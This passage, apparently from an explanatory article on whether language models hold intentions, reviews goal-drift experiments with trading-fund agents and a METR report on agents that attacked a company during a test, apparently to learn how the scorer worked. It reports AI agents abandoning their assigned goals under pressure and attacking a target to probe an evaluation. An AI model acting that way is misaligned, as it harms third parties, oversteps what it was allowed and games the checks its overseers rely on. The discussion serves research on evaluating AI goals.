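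The models with the weaker prompt gave up a goal that they had neither achieved nor found impossible, but this may not violate Cohen and Levesque's persistence condition. A fund manager might pursue low emissions only because the fund's owners want them. Emails from stakeholders who want profits are evidence against that reason, so a manager with this kind of relativised commitment could properly respond to them. The stronger prompt rules out this reading. Arike and colleagues also found that messages worked best when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful, harmless or honest. An email might argue, for example, that higher profits would help pensioners. The models may have been serving another goal that they already had.

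### Returning to the original goal

A second series tested whether the models would stop pursuing a goal at the right time. The lasting goal was low emissions, but the model first had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size. The model had to check the fund's size with a tool, notice that the fund had reached the target, and switch to the lasting goal. This corresponds to two of Cohen and Levesque's conditions, that an agent keeps track of its success and that it drops a goal once it believes the goal has been achieved.

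Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 such runs, some of which also included the emails and news. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Arike and colleagues also measured drift through *inaction*, the extra share of the fund still in the profitable but polluting companies at the end. This was consistently larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost none of the wrong shares after the switch, but it increasingly failed to sell those it already held.

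They then tested whether the models drifted because the original goal lay so far back in the input. Distance alone does not seem to explain the drift, which was much lower in nearly every case when they replaced the profit-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. The models seem to have been copying their own past behaviour, as an agent in the last column of the table would. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

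If the explanation is right, the good results with the stronger prompt are also weaker evidence of commitment, because a model could keep to its goal in those runs by doing the same thing every quarter. The runs in which it had to change its behaviour are better evidence.

All four models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare newer models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did too well on it for the results to be informative. *Inherited Goal Drift: Contextual Pressure Can Undermine Agentic Goals* (2026) returns to the subject.

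### Stated plans and stored intentions

Besides persistence, Cohen and Levesque require an agent to believe that it is about to do what it intends, and a language model can at least be asked whether it does. Arike and colleagues had each model state its goal at the end of a run in which it faced both the switch and the outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs, so the answers agreed well with the trades. But the models answered after trading, and could have worked out their goals from the record of what they had done. A better test of the belief condition would be to ask the model in advance what trades it will make next quarter.

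Ward and colleagues report one conversation in which GPT-4 stated a plan before acting on it. Its task was to make the user say "banana", which the user would do only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed "monkey" first, steered the conversation towards that word, and turned to "banana" once the user had said "monkey". This is a single example, and the prompt had told GPT-4 to write out its reasoning.

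A plan can also predict an action without guiding it. One can test for guidance by altering the plan and seeing whether the action changes, much as one can reverse an intention in BOID and run the program again. Arike and colleagues did something similar when they had two models continue from each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some drift through action when it took over from GPT-4o mini. However, the records contained trades as well as reasoning, so either could have caused the changes, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

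A designer might try to solve the problem by giving a language model an explicit store of intentions. Ward and colleagues note that BDI frameworks do not combine easily with systems that learn from statistics, but a program built around the model could hold the store without changing the model itself. In the trading test, a filter like IRMA's could reject every purchase that conflicts with the fund's goal. The model would then buy no more of the wrong shares, but it could still fail to sell those it already had, because a filter only blocks actions. The program would also have to prompt the model to consider what to sell, which is the problem-posing role that Bratman gives to intentions. Running the same model with and without the store would measure what the store contributes. Any resulting commitment would belong to the model and the program together.

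### Evidence for an ascribed purpose

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that a group of AI agents that had attacked a company during a test seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked. Notes that the agents wrote before the attack would be better evidence of this motive than explanations they gave afterwards. An experimenter could also repeat the test in a sealed environment and tell the agents in advance how the scorer works. If they then did not attack the company, this would be evidence that they had originally attacked it to learn about the scorer. If they attacked as often as before, they probably had some other purpose, or none.

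To show that the agents were committed to finding out, the experimenter would have to make the attack harder or offer an easier way to do well in the test, and see whether they kept trying. Either change adds text to what the agents read, which might alter their behaviour for unrelated reasons, as may have happened when GPT-4 refused to translate. The experimenter would need control runs with added text of similar length that does not reveal how the scorer works, and enough repetitions to separate a real difference from chance.
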